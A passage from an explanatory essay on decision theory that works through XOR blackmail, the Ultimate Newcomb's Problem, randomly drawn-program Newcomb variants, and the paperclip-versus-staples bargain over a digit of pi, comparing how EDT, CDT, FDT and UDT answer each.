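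An EDT homeowner who chose her policy before any letter could arrive would see these averages and decide to refuse. If she instead decides after receiving the letter, she adds its arrival to her evidence, so she knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. Supposing that she pays, she infers that there are no termites and that she loses $1,000. Supposing that she refuses, she infers that the house has termites and that she loses $1,000,000. She pays because paying is much better news.

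The predictor's selection creates the correlation she relies on. Payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites among all homeowners, but among those who receive the letter, none of the payers have termites and all of the refusers do. Statisticians call this collider bias, which occurs when two unrelated characteristics become correlated in a sample because both affect which cases get into it. An EDT agent conditions on being in the sample and treats the correlation as a reason to act.

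The predictor doesn't need to be especially good at forecasting to get the money. Suppose its forecasts are 99% accurate, regardless of the state of the house and what the homeowner would do. An EDT homeowner who has the letter expects to lose about $1,102 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses. At these stakes, she pays as long as the accuracy is above about 51.3%. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a competent predictor that knows someone follows EDT can reliably extract money from her by bringing her well-chosen good news.

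A CDT homeowner refuses. After reading the letter, she gives termites some probability t, which depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. If she thought paying and refusing were equally likely, t stays at 1%, and if she was certain she would refuse, it rises to 100%. Paying can't affect whether she has termites, so she uses the same t for both options. Her expected cost is t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and t × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so refusing is $1,000 cheaper whatever t is.

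An FDT homeowner also refuses, but she compares what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" on reading the letter with what would happen if it returned "refuse". The predictor would have forecast either output, so she would get a letter 99% of the time with "pay", when the house is sound, and 1% of the time with "refuse", when it has termites. The chance of termites is 1% either way, so her expected loss is $10,990 with "pay" and $10,000 with "refuse". A UDT homeowner makes the same comparison directly between the two policies.

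Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with a case where both agents have termites and have refused to pay. They ask each agent what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and it would have lost another $1,000. For that to be true, the infallible predictor would have to have made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have forecast the payment and sent no letter.

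### How EDT's defenders can reply

The most direct reply on EDT's behalf is to compare the people who received the letter. Those who paid lost $1,000 and those who refused lost $1,000,000, so an adviser who cares about how recipients fare should tell them to pay. The comparison is accurate, but the predictor chose who is in it. Suppose there are 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, with 100 infested houses in each group. The letter reaches only the 9,900 payers with sound houses and the 100 refusers with termites, so the comparison leaves out 9,900 refusers who lost nothing and 100 payers who lost $1,000,000 each. In total, each group loses $100 million to termites, and the payers also give the predictor $9.9 million.

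An evidentialist can accept all of this and answer that the homeowner is no longer choosing for 10,000 people. She has the letter, and she knows that if she pays, she will turn out to have no termites. Schwarz's blackmail victim reasons similarly when he refuses to consider a world where nobody blackmailed him. But under CDT only he should pay, because his payment can prevent a disaster and hers prevents nothing.

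Two older defences of EDT don't help here. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the "tickle defence" for cases in which a hidden cause, such as a lesion, produces both a desire to smoke and cancer. An agent that notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking tells it nothing further. In XOR blackmail, even if the homeowner knows her own desires perfectly, the letter still makes her action evidence about the state of the house. Richard Jeffrey's ratification requires an agent to choose an act that still looks best once it supposes it has chosen it. Paying passes this test, because an EDT agent that is sure it will pay still prefers to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT avoids the trap only if the agent gives zero probability to paying, and so cannot condition on it.

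Some philosophers defend the evidentialist verdict in a similar case, which Gallow calls Sticker in *Decision and foreknowledge*. There are two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One holds a toy and the other holds coal. You have a purely decorative sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle that has seen the future tells you that the gift you put it on will be the one with the toy. According to Gallow, Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own gift is a rational way to get the toy. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a decision theory that gives the same advice but agrees with CDT in cases involving only ordinary prediction.

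Hitchcock reverses the order of two steps in CDT. A CDT agent first updates on its evidence and then supposes that it acts. Under Hitchcock's rule, the agent first supposes the act, using the probabilities it had before seeing the evidence, and then updates. If you suppose that the sticker goes on your gift, the toy is equally likely to be in either gift. The oracle's statement then rules out your sister's gift, so you are certain to get the toy. If the homeowner's letter came from an oracle that had seen the future, she should also pay under Hitchcock's rule. She would suppose that she pays, with the chance of termites still at 1%, and the oracle's statement would then rule out termites.

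Gallow sides with CDT and asks how the choice looks to someone better informed. Suppose your sister has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and you can see inside both gifts. Whichever one holds the toy, you can see that she is spending $90 and changing nothing. Gallow thinks people who want to pay are confusing control over what they have reason to believe with control over the facts. A pest inspector who had examined the homeowner's house would likewise see that her payment changes nothing. Gallow expects this argument to persuade causalists and accepts that it may not persuade others. But evidentialists still have to explain why, the day before the letter came, the homeowner would have chosen to refuse.

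An EDT agent wrongly refuses to pay Nesov's predictor because it updates on the request, and it wrongly pays the termite blackmailer because it updates on the letter. In both problems, it judges the action only by the cases consistent with the predictor's message, although its policy helps determine what happens in the other cases.

### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

The selected fact in XOR blackmail is about a house, while the one in Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) is mathematical. Box A holds $1,000. Box B displays the number 1033 and pays $1,000,000 if that number is prime and nothing if it is composite. The predictor put a prime there if it expected the agent to take only box B, and a composite if it expected the agent to take both. It has been right 99.9% of the time.

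A separate lottery draws a number at random and pays the agent $2,000,000 if that number is composite. Today it also drew 1033. The agent has played a few thousand times without a match, so the coincidence is not suspicious. The predictor knew the lottery number when it made its forecast, and it is just as accurate on days when the numbers match. The agent has two minutes to choose, and a trolley will run it over if it tries to factor the number.

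Under CDT, the agent should take both boxes. The number is already in box B and the lottery has already been drawn, so taking box A adds $1,000.

EDT also advises taking both, for a different reason. If the agent takes only box B, 1033 is very probably prime, so the agent gets $1,000,000 from the box and nothing from the lottery. If it takes both, 1033 is very probably composite, so it gets $1,000 from box A and $2,000,000 from the lottery. With the 0.1% error rate included, the average payoff is $1,001,000 for taking one box and $2,000,000 for taking both.

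FDT and UDT advise taking only box B. In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021), Soares compares the theories over all days, not only the days when the numbers match. For clarity, he assumes that the predictor puts the lottery's number in box B whenever that is consistent with its forecast. The table ignores forecasting errors and assumes that the lottery is equally likely to draw a prime or a composite.

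| Policy | Lottery draws a prime | Lottery draws a composite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both (CDT) | $1,000 | $2,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both only if the numbers match (EDT) | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 | $1,500,500 |
| Always take only box B (FDT, UDT) | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The EDT agent needs its own row because it takes only box B on ordinary days, when its choice gives it no evidence about the lottery. One commenter thought this made the agent impossible to predict. If the lottery draws a prime and the predictor puts the same prime in box B, the agent sees a match and takes both boxes, so the prediction is wrong. Soares replied that the predictor only has to choose a different prime. The agent then sees no match, takes only box B and collects $1,000,000. The agent's policy loses money when the lottery draws a composite, because the predictor can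 copy that number into box B. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $2,001,000 instead of the $3,000,000 it would have had by always taking one box.

All three agents win the lottery equally often, but their policies affect when they see a match. An agent that always takes one box sees a match only when the lottery has drawn a prime, which means the agent has lost the lottery. An EDT agent sees a match only when it has won. Like the termite blackmailer's letter, the match depends on both the agent's policy and a fact outside the agent's control, which makes the policy and the fact look connected.

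A CDT agent holds everything about 1033 fixed, including its presence in box B. An EDT agent doesn't know whether 1033 is prime and treats its own choice as evidence about this, so it chooses as though it could make the number composite. Several commenters noticed themselves reasoning this way, and one called the premise absurd while still preferring both boxes. An FDT agent holds the properties of 1033 fixed but imagines a different number in box B. Soares explains that the number in the box depends on the agent's action and the lottery's number does not, so the agent should not imagine the two changing together. Choosing one box goes with a prime in the box because the predictor looked for a prime.

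The number 1033 is prime, as some commenters worked out, so an agent that takes only box B gets $1,000,000 today and nothing from the lottery. Taking both boxes would have paid $1,001,000, but a predictor that is nearly always right would rarely have shown a prime to an agent that takes both.

Yudkowsky stipulates that the predictor chooses its number independently of the lottery's. A commenter under *The Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* pointed out that this can't hold against an agent that takes both boxes only on a match, because the predictor has to avoid the lottery's number whenever that number is prime. The commenter suggested stipulating instead that the lottery draws its number independently of the predictor. That is enough for FDT's argument, which requires only that the agent's policy not influence the draw.

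Commenters on Soares's analysis objected that the problem still doesn't specify how the predictor decides whether to create a match. If the predictor always puts a prime in box B when the lottery draws a composite, an EDT agent never sees a match, always takes one box, and earns as much as an FDT agent. Soares accepts that the theories can tie in such edge cases but maintains that EDT never does better than FDT.

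A larger change to the selection rule does reverse the recommendation. One commenter imagined a predictor that runs the game only on days when the lottery's number suits its forecast, so the two numbers always match. Suppose the agent is guaranteed one game and collects the lottery's payout only for that day. If its policy is to take one box, the predictor waits for a prime and the agent gets $1,000,000. If its policy is to take both, the predictor waits for a composite and the agent gets $2,001,000. FDT and UDT therefore recommend taking both boxes. The agent still can't change whether 1033 is prime or what the lottery draws on any given day, but its policy determines which day's draw counts. Yudkowsky's version excludes this rule, because the agent has already played thousands of games in which the numbers differed.

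## When the prediction matches the agent by chance

The blackmailer in the termite problem studies the homeowner before writing to her. But a predictor could also run a program picked at random that happens to be exactly the agent's own. Its forecast of the agent would then be perfect, although nobody chose the program to predict the agent. Two problems on LessWrong concern whether an agent should treat such a forecast like the one in Newcomb's problem.

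The LessWrong user Tapatakt posted the earlier one, *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, on 11 April 2025, according to the site's *Decision Theory* index page. It came out of a project on commitment races, in which each agent rushes to commit first so that the others have to adapt to it. James Faville led the project under the Supervised Program for Alignment Research.

### A program drawn from a pool

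The problem starts with a fixed pool of computer programs in one language. Each program takes two whole numbers as input, outputs either "take 1 box" or "take 2 boxes", contains no unreachable code, and stops within some very large number of steps. These limits make the pool finite, though still astronomically large, and each program in it has its own number.

A programmer submits one program from the pool as the player. The predictor draws a program from the same pool, with every program equally likely, and runs it with that program's own number given twice as input. If the drawn program outputs "take 1 box", the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box. Otherwise it leaves that box empty. The second box always holds $1,000. The player then receives two numbers, its own and the drawn program's, and takes either the first box or both. If the numbers are equal, the predictor has drawn the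 player's own program.

Tapatakt asks what the program should do when it sees two equal numbers, and what a programmer should write it to do then. The goal in both questions is for the player to win as much money as possible.

From the program's side, this looks like Newcomb's problem. The predictor has run the same code on the same input, so the drawn program's output must match the player's. The player gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes two.

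The programmer gets a different answer by comparing two programs. One-on-Match takes one box if the numbers are equal and both boxes otherwise. Always-Two takes both boxes in every case.

| Program submitted | Predictor draws One-on-Match | Predictor draws Always-Two |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-Match | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always-Two | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor draws any other program, both submissions take two boxes and win the same amount. Always-Two therefore never wins less, and in one case it wins $1,000 more.

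Let s be the share of programs in the pool that output "take 1 box" when they receive their own number twice. The first box is full with probability s, whichever program the programmer submits, so no program can average more than s × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is what Always-Two averages. If the pool contains N programs, One-on-Match averages $1,000/N less because it leaves the second box behind in one draw out of N.

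As with the termite letter, a player's own program helps determine whether it sees a match, so comparing only the players who see one is misleading. Among those players, the ones who take one box all win $1,000,000 and the ones who take two all win $1,000. Suppose the programmer submitted One-on-Match and the predictor drew it. If the programmer had submitted Always-Two instead, the predictor would still have drawn One-on-Match and filled the box. The player would have seen two different numbers and won $1,001,000.

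### The opposite twin

A commenter under *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* reduced the pool to two programs, the player's and a twin that differs only in making the opposite choice when the numbers match. Both take two boxes when the numbers differ. The predictor draws each program with probability one half.

| Player's choice on a match | Predictor draws the player's program | Predictor draws the twin | Average |
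|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

If the player takes one box on a match, its twin takes two, so the first box is empty whenever the predictor draws the twin. If the player takes two, the twin takes one, so the player collects a full box whenever the predictor draws the twin. Either way, the box is full in half of all draws. The player appears to control what is in the box when the predictor draws its own program, but the twin reverses the effect in the other half of the draws. The only remaining difference is the $1,000 that a one-boxing player leaves behind half of the time, which is worth $500 on average.

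The commenter thought that the intuition in favour of one-boxing is not quite legitimate, because it assumes that a player can increase the number of one-boxers in the pool. Another commenter had at first allowed for a tiny effect of this kind, because the player is itself one of the N programs. Tapatakt replied that there is no effect, since the programmer picks a program already in the pool and doesn't add one.

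The commenter who suggested the tiny effect also pointed out that a cleverer program, which recognises its twin and treats it differently, would have an opposite twin too, and so on without end. The commenter thought this regress had the same structure as some commitment races.

In a large pool with a limit on running time, a few programs may lack an exact twin, because reversing the output takes an extra step. The programmer's argument still holds, because s is the same whether or not every program has an exact twin.

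### Reasoning as a possible copy

Tapatakt compares three common defences of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and of paying in counterfactual mugging. On the "universal precommitment" defence, an agent should do whatever it would have been wise to commit to in advance. On the "functional" defence, the agent controls the output of its decision function wherever that function runs, including in the predictor's model. On the "anthropic" defence, the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation the predictor runs to make its forecast.

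The anthropic defence lets a causal agent take one box. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs one perfect simulation, so the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the real agent, leaving box A behind costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in front of the real agent. One-boxing therefore gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average. In counterfactual mugging, if the predictor runs one simulation on heads and none on tails, the same reasoning values paying at $4,950, as an updateless agent does using the probabilities before the toss.

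This defence needs three assumptions that the other two don't. The predictor has to run something in the agent's position, whereas a predictor that proves a theorem about the agent's code may never create a copy. The copy also has to want money for the original. And the agent has to avoid counting one reward several times. Suppose a predictor asks for $101 on tails and gives $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads instead of one. An agent that is asked to pay may give itself a two-thirds chance of being a simulation and value paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. Yet a policy of paying loses 50 cents per toss on average, because the two simulations together earn only one $100 and the agent has counted it twice.

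In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, the three defences normally lead to the same choice, but with a randomly drawn program they lead to different ones. Precommitment supports Always-Two. The functional defence supports taking one box when there is a match, because the same function fills the box and chooses from it. The anthropic defence also supports taking one box. Tapatakt argues that a program that sees two equal numbers is almost certainly the drawn program, because the drawn program always sees equal numbers and the player almost never does.

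Those odds are right only for a program that doesn't know which program the programmer submitted. If it knows that it is the submission, it can infer from equal numbers that the predictor has drawn it as well. Over a million rounds with a pool of a million programs, the predictor would draw the submission about once. In that round the submission runs once as the drawn program and once as the player, with the same input, so it is equally likely to be either. One-boxing still looks $499,500 better, so the correction doesn't change the anthropic conclusion.

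A commenter objected that the anthropic argument brings in a new aim. A drawn program that takes one box fills the first box for whoever is playing. That suits a program that cares equally about every player's winnings, but a program that wants to outscore other players gains nothing from it. Tapatakt replied that only the player's money counts, and that a drawn program cares about it too.

### The Lucky Omega Problem

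Tapatakt later reworked the puzzle as *Lucky Omega Problem*. In it, a programmer has spent years answering a predictor's decision problems by submitting a program to play each one. After about three million problems, the programmer writes a universal Agent that maximises the programmer's utility, and from then on pastes each new problem into the Agent's code and submits the code.

In the newest problem, the predictor draws a program X from all programs up to a certain length. The player receives "YES" if its source code matches X's and "NO" otherwise, while X always receives "YES". Each program then produces an output, and anything other than "COOPERATE" counts as defecting. The programmer's payment depends on both outputs.

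| | X cooperates | X defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R | 0 |
| Player defects | T | P |

The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T > R > P > 0. Defecting gives the player's side a higher payoff whatever X does, but mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. The payoffs from the boxes in the earlier problem follow the same order, with T at $1,001,000, R at $1,000,000 and P at $1,000. The Agent receives "YES", and the question is whether it should cooperate.

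Tapatakt closes several loopholes so the Agent can be confident of its situation. The language has a function that returns a program's own source code. The draw strongly favours simple programs, and the programmer has made the Agent's code very compact, so the Agent needn't worry that it is running inside a larger program that reverses its answer. The Agent's utility function also ignores everything outside the problem written into its code.

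Tapatakt considers four approaches and concludes that three of them recommend cooperating. Under CDT with uncertainty about being a copy, the Agent reasons that it is probably X, in which case cooperating causes a large gain for the programmer. (By the counting argument above, the odds should again be even, since the Agent can infer from its own code that it is the submission. At the stakes of the earlier problem, cooperating is still clearly better.) A CDT agent that was sure it was the player would defect.

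Under FDT, the Agent treats itself as a function that certainly determines what X does and may also determine what the player does. It wants X to cooperate and the player to defect, but X's cooperation is worth more, so it cooperates. A third approach, which Tapatakt tentatively calls "some version of LDT" (logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT), also covers programs that aren't exact copies of the Agent. Many programs that X could be use the same decision procedure as the Agent, and the programmer's expected utility before the draw is higher if that procedure makes all of them cooperate.

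UDT is the exception. On Tapatakt's reading, the Agent should behave as the best program in its place would, which means never cooperating. An always-defecting program gets the highest available payoff against every X. A program that cooperates on "YES" does better against a copy of itself than the defector does against a copy of itself, but the programmer can't choose which program the predictor draws. When the predictor draws the cooperator, submitting the cooperator earns only R, less than the T that a defector would have earned.

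Even an Agent that cooperates would agree that the programmer should have sent the defector instead. Newcomb's problem doesn't create this conflict between the agent's choice and the programmer's. LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests a predictor that has been right in all 67 earlier games, perhaps because it reasons from something like a brain scan. A programmer who expects such a predictor submits an agent that takes one box, and the agent is content to do so when its turn comes.

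### Different odds and different suppositions

In the main reply to both posts, a commenter argued that the two answers maximise over different probability distributions. If the predictor were certain to draw the player's own program, the programmer would submit a cooperator too. If the predictor draws at random, the programmer submits a defector, because X is then uncorrelated with the submitted program. An Agent that sees "YES" has to choose one distribution, and it can't do best under both.

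The commenter under *Lucky Omega Problem* thought no hidden fact settles the choice and called it "totally up for grabs", but leaned towards the probabilities given a match because the Agent came into existence with "YES" in front of it and was never uncertain about the draw. The commenter added that the programmer could have sent a lump of code that always defects. Another commenter thought the UDT answer was right and saw nothing strange in it.

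This reply explains why a programmer who hasn't seen the draw disagrees with an agent that has. However, the two can disagree even when they use the same odds. In the box problem, an FDT agent that picks its policy before the draw has a 1/N chance of a match. If its function returns "take 1 box" on a match, the agent wins $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. One-boxing then appears to gain $999,000/N on average, although the agent hasn't updated on anything. The programmer, using the same 1/N, finds that one-boxing loses $1,000/N.

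The programmer imagines submitting another program while the pool stays as it is. The FDT agent imagines that its program gave a different output everywhere it runs, including in the pool. This supposition is impossible, but FDT depends on it. As a commenter under *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* put it, Always-Two can "change logic itself" so that it somehow outputs "take 1 box" despite its source code, and a programmer can't do that.

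An FDT agent that thinks this way should also consider its opposite twin. If the twin runs the same decision function and reverses the result, then supposing a different output also changes what the twin does. When the predictor is equally likely to draw either program, the sums are those in the twin table, and two-boxing wins by $500 in the two-program pool. But with the boxes' payoffs, FDT favours one-boxing if the twin is less than 99.9% as likely to be drawn as the agent's own program. The draw in the later problem favours simple programs, so a twin that needed extra code to reverse its answer would be less likely to be drawn than the Agent and would not cancel its influence. The programmer can ignore these probabilities because, whatever X is, a program that always defects earns at least as much as one that cooperates on "YES", and it earns more if X is that same cooperator.

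What UDT recommends depends on the same question. McAllister's formula doesn't specify how the weight of each history depends on the policy. If the drawn program's behaviour stays fixed while the agent considers other policies, UDT recommends defecting. If a drawn copy of the agent changes its behaviour along with the agent, UDT may recommend cooperating. Tapatakt says only that universal precommitment seems closest to what UDT means.

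Tapatakt points out that either recommendation has a drawback. If the Agent should cooperate, a simple program that doesn't reason about goals can earn more than a perfect reasoner, even though nobody set out to predict the reasoner. If the Agent should defect, a logical link between its output and something that affects its utility isn't always a reason to act. Tapatakt suggests that a prediction might matter only when it shares a common cause with the behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both the forecast and the choice. In the random draw, X would have run the same code even if the programmer had never written the Agent.

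### Tiny stakes and missing details

One reader of *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* regretted spending an hour on it, because the puzzle concerns an "unfathomably small" amount of money. The difference between the two programs is indeed only $1,000/N, and N is enormous. The reader added that a deep puzzle should survive in a simpler and more compelling form. The two-program pool partly meets that standard, since the same disagreement is worth $500 there.

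Commenters raised technical objections to the use of program numbers. When the step limit is large, the pool contains so many programs that writing down a program's number takes about as many symbols as the limit allows steps. Under many encodings, no program could therefore check whether two numbers were equal before running out of time. Tapatakt accepted this and proposed telling the player directly whether the programs match, as the later problem does. Another commenter objected that a programmer who doesn't know how the numbering works can't calculate what any program will earn. The programmer can't calculate the total because s is unknown, but s is the same for every submission, so it doesn't affect which one earns more.

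A more serious objection is that the problem doesn't say how a program comes to be the player. Most programs in the pool have no goals, and a running program can't tell whether it is the player, the drawn program or both. One commenter argued that each way of choosing the player creates a different problem with its own best strategy. If the predictor runs the game for every program in turn, they thought one-boxing on equal numbers was best by a very small margin. If programs that would one-box are even slightly less likely to get to play, two-boxing is best, because losing the chance to play matters far more than what happens on a match. The story of the programmer and the Agent in *Lucky Omega Problem* answers much of this by specifying who submits the player and why.

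The programmer's case for two-boxing is just as sensitive to the way the predictor picks its program. Suppose that with probability ε the predictor deliberately uses the player's own program, and otherwise draws at random. A policy of one-boxing on a match gains $999,000 when the predictor is aiming at the player and loses an average of $1,000/N when it isn't. One-boxing is therefore the better policy if

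ε/(1 − ε) > 1/(999N).

In a pool of two programs, a suspicion of about 0.05% that somebody aimed the prediction is enough to favour One-on-Match. In a pool of a million, about one in a billion is enough. These thresholds apply to choosing a policy before any match appears, so an updateless programmer with even a slight doubt that the draw was random would submit One-on-Match. A match that is certain to be a coincidence gives that programmer no reason to one-box, but in a large pool almost any chance that somebody aimed the prediction is reason enough to follow the advice for Newcomb's problem and one-box.

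In the comments on *Lucky Omega Problem*, the commenter who leaned towards cooperating was also asked whether the same attitude meant refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. The commenter replied that it depended on the logical coin. They would certainly not pay if the coin were 1 + 1 = 2, but probably would if it were a suitably complex statement, out of loyalty to a very recent self who had not yet known the answer. They would also want some proof that nobody had chosen the statement adversarially, and were not sure such a proof was possible.

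## When the fact is already settled by mathematics

An agent offered a bargain about a digit of pi can check the digit by calculation alone. It then knows that the other outcome was never possible, and the digit may look as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2. Before the calculation, it considered odd and even equally likely and wanted to be an agent that pays. People who work on these problems disagree about whether it should still act on those earlier probabilities afterwards.

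### A universe of paperclips or staples

In Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), the agent is a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about how many paperclips there are. When the agent wakes up, the predictor says it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it to be odd. Because the digit is odd, the predictor has made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and put the paperclip maximiser in control. Had the digit been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and put a staples maximiser in control. The paperclip maximiser calculates the digit itself and gets the same answer.

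A staples maximiser then asks it to hand over the universe, arguing that before they knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal under which whoever got control gave it to the other.

| Arrangement | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average paperclips at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples | 5 × 10^9 |
| Each hands over control | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips | 5 × 10^19 |

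The deal multiplies the average number of both paperclips and staples by ten billion. It is the better policy for the paperclip maximiser as long as its earlier probability for an even digit was above about one in ten billion. But the digit is odd, so handing over control now means no paperclips.

Dai saw a difficulty with either answer. If the staples maximiser is right, agents should apparently honour deals they would have made before learning certain mathematical facts. He asked whether those facts include the first digit of pi, or 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, he asked whether it follows that the agent should have turned the deal down even before it knew the digit.

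His practical example is two people building an AI together and negotiating over its goals. They don't yet know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them. They could fix the weights on their goals now, and probably get them wrong, or let the AI set the weights later, by a bargaining formula, when it knows more. They could also follow the staples maximiser's reasoning and bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

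CDT and EDT agents would keep the universe, since they would lose 10^10 paperclips by giving it up and gain none. What a UDT agent would do is unsettled, because UDT's definition doesn't specify whether an agent should set aside its calculations as well as its observations. The same question is open for an FDT agent that chooses whole policies.

### The argument from writing a successor

Vladimir Slepnev argued for paying in the comments on Dai's post, and again a week later in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). He thought the problem was equivalent to counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, so he used Nesov's dollar amounts.

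1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Committing in advance can be treated as a decision problem in which an AI writes a successor program.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a program P that will face the bargain over the millionth digit of pi, and that the AI receives P's winnings. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P will have as much computing power as it needs.
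4. The AI has only one thing to decide about P, which is whether P pays if asked.
5. That decision amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An AI that gives the digit even odds should accept the bet, so it should write P to pay. By step 1, the AI should also pay when it faces the bargain itself, even if it can then calculate the digit.

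P's extra computing power makes no difference in step 5, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even. P can confirm that the digit is even when it receives the request, but it can't use the calculation to pay in some cases and refuse in others. The bet is worth $4,950 on average to the AI that writes P.

Slepnev found the conclusion startling. It seems to require an AI to start with a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements, and to follow it forever. The AI would keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4. He conceded that the argument might show only that probabilities are an odd way to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

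Step 1 is also open to doubt. A commenter asked for a proof that doing what you would have committed to is always at least as good as the alternatives. Another correctly replied that there can't be a general proof, because in some possible universe agents could be punished for following that rule. But the argument needs only a case in which the AI writing P would clearly be worse off with a program that refuses, and at even odds this is such a case.

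### Nesov's reply

Nesov answered that an updateless agent doesn't have to set aside everything it has learned. In his account, UDT works by having agents in different possible situations coordinate. They identify the knowledge they all share, choose one strategy based on it, and then each applies that strategy to what it alone knows. After a coin toss, the agent that saw heads and the agent that saw tails share all their knowledge except the result, so each has to set aside only the result.

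A digit of pi is different because both sides can calculate it. Nesov concluded that the paperclip and staples maximisers may use the digit when they coordinate. Since the digit is odd, the world in which it is even doesn't matter, so the staples maximiser has nothing to offer and the paperclip maximiser can "take the whole pie".

He applied the same idea to the successor argument, saying that P could act on the digit's value even though the AI writing P can't calculate it. Another commenter pointed out that this gives P no further options, because P receives the request only if the digit has the unfavourable parity. Nesov agreed that P had only one choice left, and said it should refuse. Slepnev first wrote that Nesov's point defeated his argument, then added that it didn't.

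Under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Nesov explained the difference more generally. A UDT agent learns from an ordinary observation only where it is in a fixed collection of possible worlds, but it can learn from a mathematical fact what those worlds are like, or whether some of them belong in the collection. The same strategy can therefore look good before the agent learns the fact and bad afterwards. The agent could have foreseen both assessments, and Nesov did not know how it should balance them. For this puzzle, he thought the answer seemed to be "don't pay up".

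He had been much less sure a week earlier. A commenter under Dai's post had asked him to suppose that the predictor described the arrangement before the agent could calculate the digit, and let the agent replace itself with an AI that would hand over control. Accepting the replacement seems right, because it offers an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10. But an agent that accepts is choosing to become an AI that is mistaken, according to Nesov's reasoning.

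Nesov replied that he no longer knew how to make decisions in problems like this. He restated the case as a game between a winner, who gets control, and a loser. If the winner cooperates, it gets nothing and the loser gets 10^20 units of what it wants. If the winner defects, it gets 10^10 and the loser gets nothing. Agents that don't know which one they are do best by agreeing to cooperate. Once they know, the winner has no reason to cooperate and the loser has no bargaining power. So learning the digit lowers what each can expect, whichever way the digit turns out, and Nesov thought this couldn't be right.

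He suggested that four agents might need to coordinate: the actual winner and loser, and an impossible pair for whom the digit was even. Elsewhere in the thread he decided that nothing was wrong after all, because an informed winner is in a stronger position and gives less away. He then edited that comment to say he had changed his mind again.

Nesov's account gives an informed agent a good reason to refuse, since nobody exists who could repay it. But an ignorant agent still has a reason to build a successor that pays. Slepnev also suggested that paying would be the better choice if the agent considered all the predictors it might meet, although he called this cheating.

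### A program that pays but still calculates

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) returns to the conflict between the AI and its successor. Slepnev wrote the notes after a September meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studied the theory of AI decision-making. He says most of the ideas were his and Paul Christiano's.

A strong agent that decides for itself should refuse to pay if it finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1. But a weak agent that can't calculate the digit would write a strong successor that pays.

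Forbidding the strong agent to calculate the digit would be a simple remedy, but it would seriously handicap the agent in an ordinary bet on whether the digit is odd or even, where it should calculate. Slepnev wanted a procedure that calculates the digit in an ordinary bet and pays in the counterfactual bargain.

The workshop's participants first tried to build a probability distribution over mathematical theories with no short proof of a contradiction, adding one axiom at a time. This could get stuck, because sometimes adding a statement and adding its negation both led to a short contradiction. They next scored each theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement A counterfactually implied B if the best-scoring theory containing both scored as well as the best one containing A. By this definition, the standard axioms of arithmetic counterfactually implied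 both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

The attempt that seemed to work uses random proofs. The agent starts with a weighted set of theories, some of which may be inconsistent. One theory might be the axioms of arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another might be the same axioms plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these must contain a contradiction, but proving it requires working out whether the digit is even, which may take a very long calculation. Short proofs are more likely to be drawn than long ones, so the agent can still get sensible answers from each theory about what would follow from an action.

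Slepnev called the resulting procedure UDT1.5, to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might be wrong. The agent A doesn't choose an action directly. It chooses a program B to run, and then returns whatever B returns. The probability that running B leads to a utility of u,

P(U = u | A runs B),

is the chance that a random valid proof from a random theory shows "if A runs B, then U = u", given that it shows "if A runs B, then U = something". The agent picks the program with the highest expected utility by these probabilities.

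The notes give no worked figures, but an example shows why choosing a program matters. Suppose the straight bet pays $100 for a correct guess about the digit and costs $100 for a wrong one, and the agent gives equal weight to the two theories.

| Offer | Program | Theory with an even digit | Theory with an odd digit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bet | Guess "even" | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
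| Straight bet | Calculate, then guess | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Counterfactual bargain | Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Counterfactual bargain | Calculate, and refuse if even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

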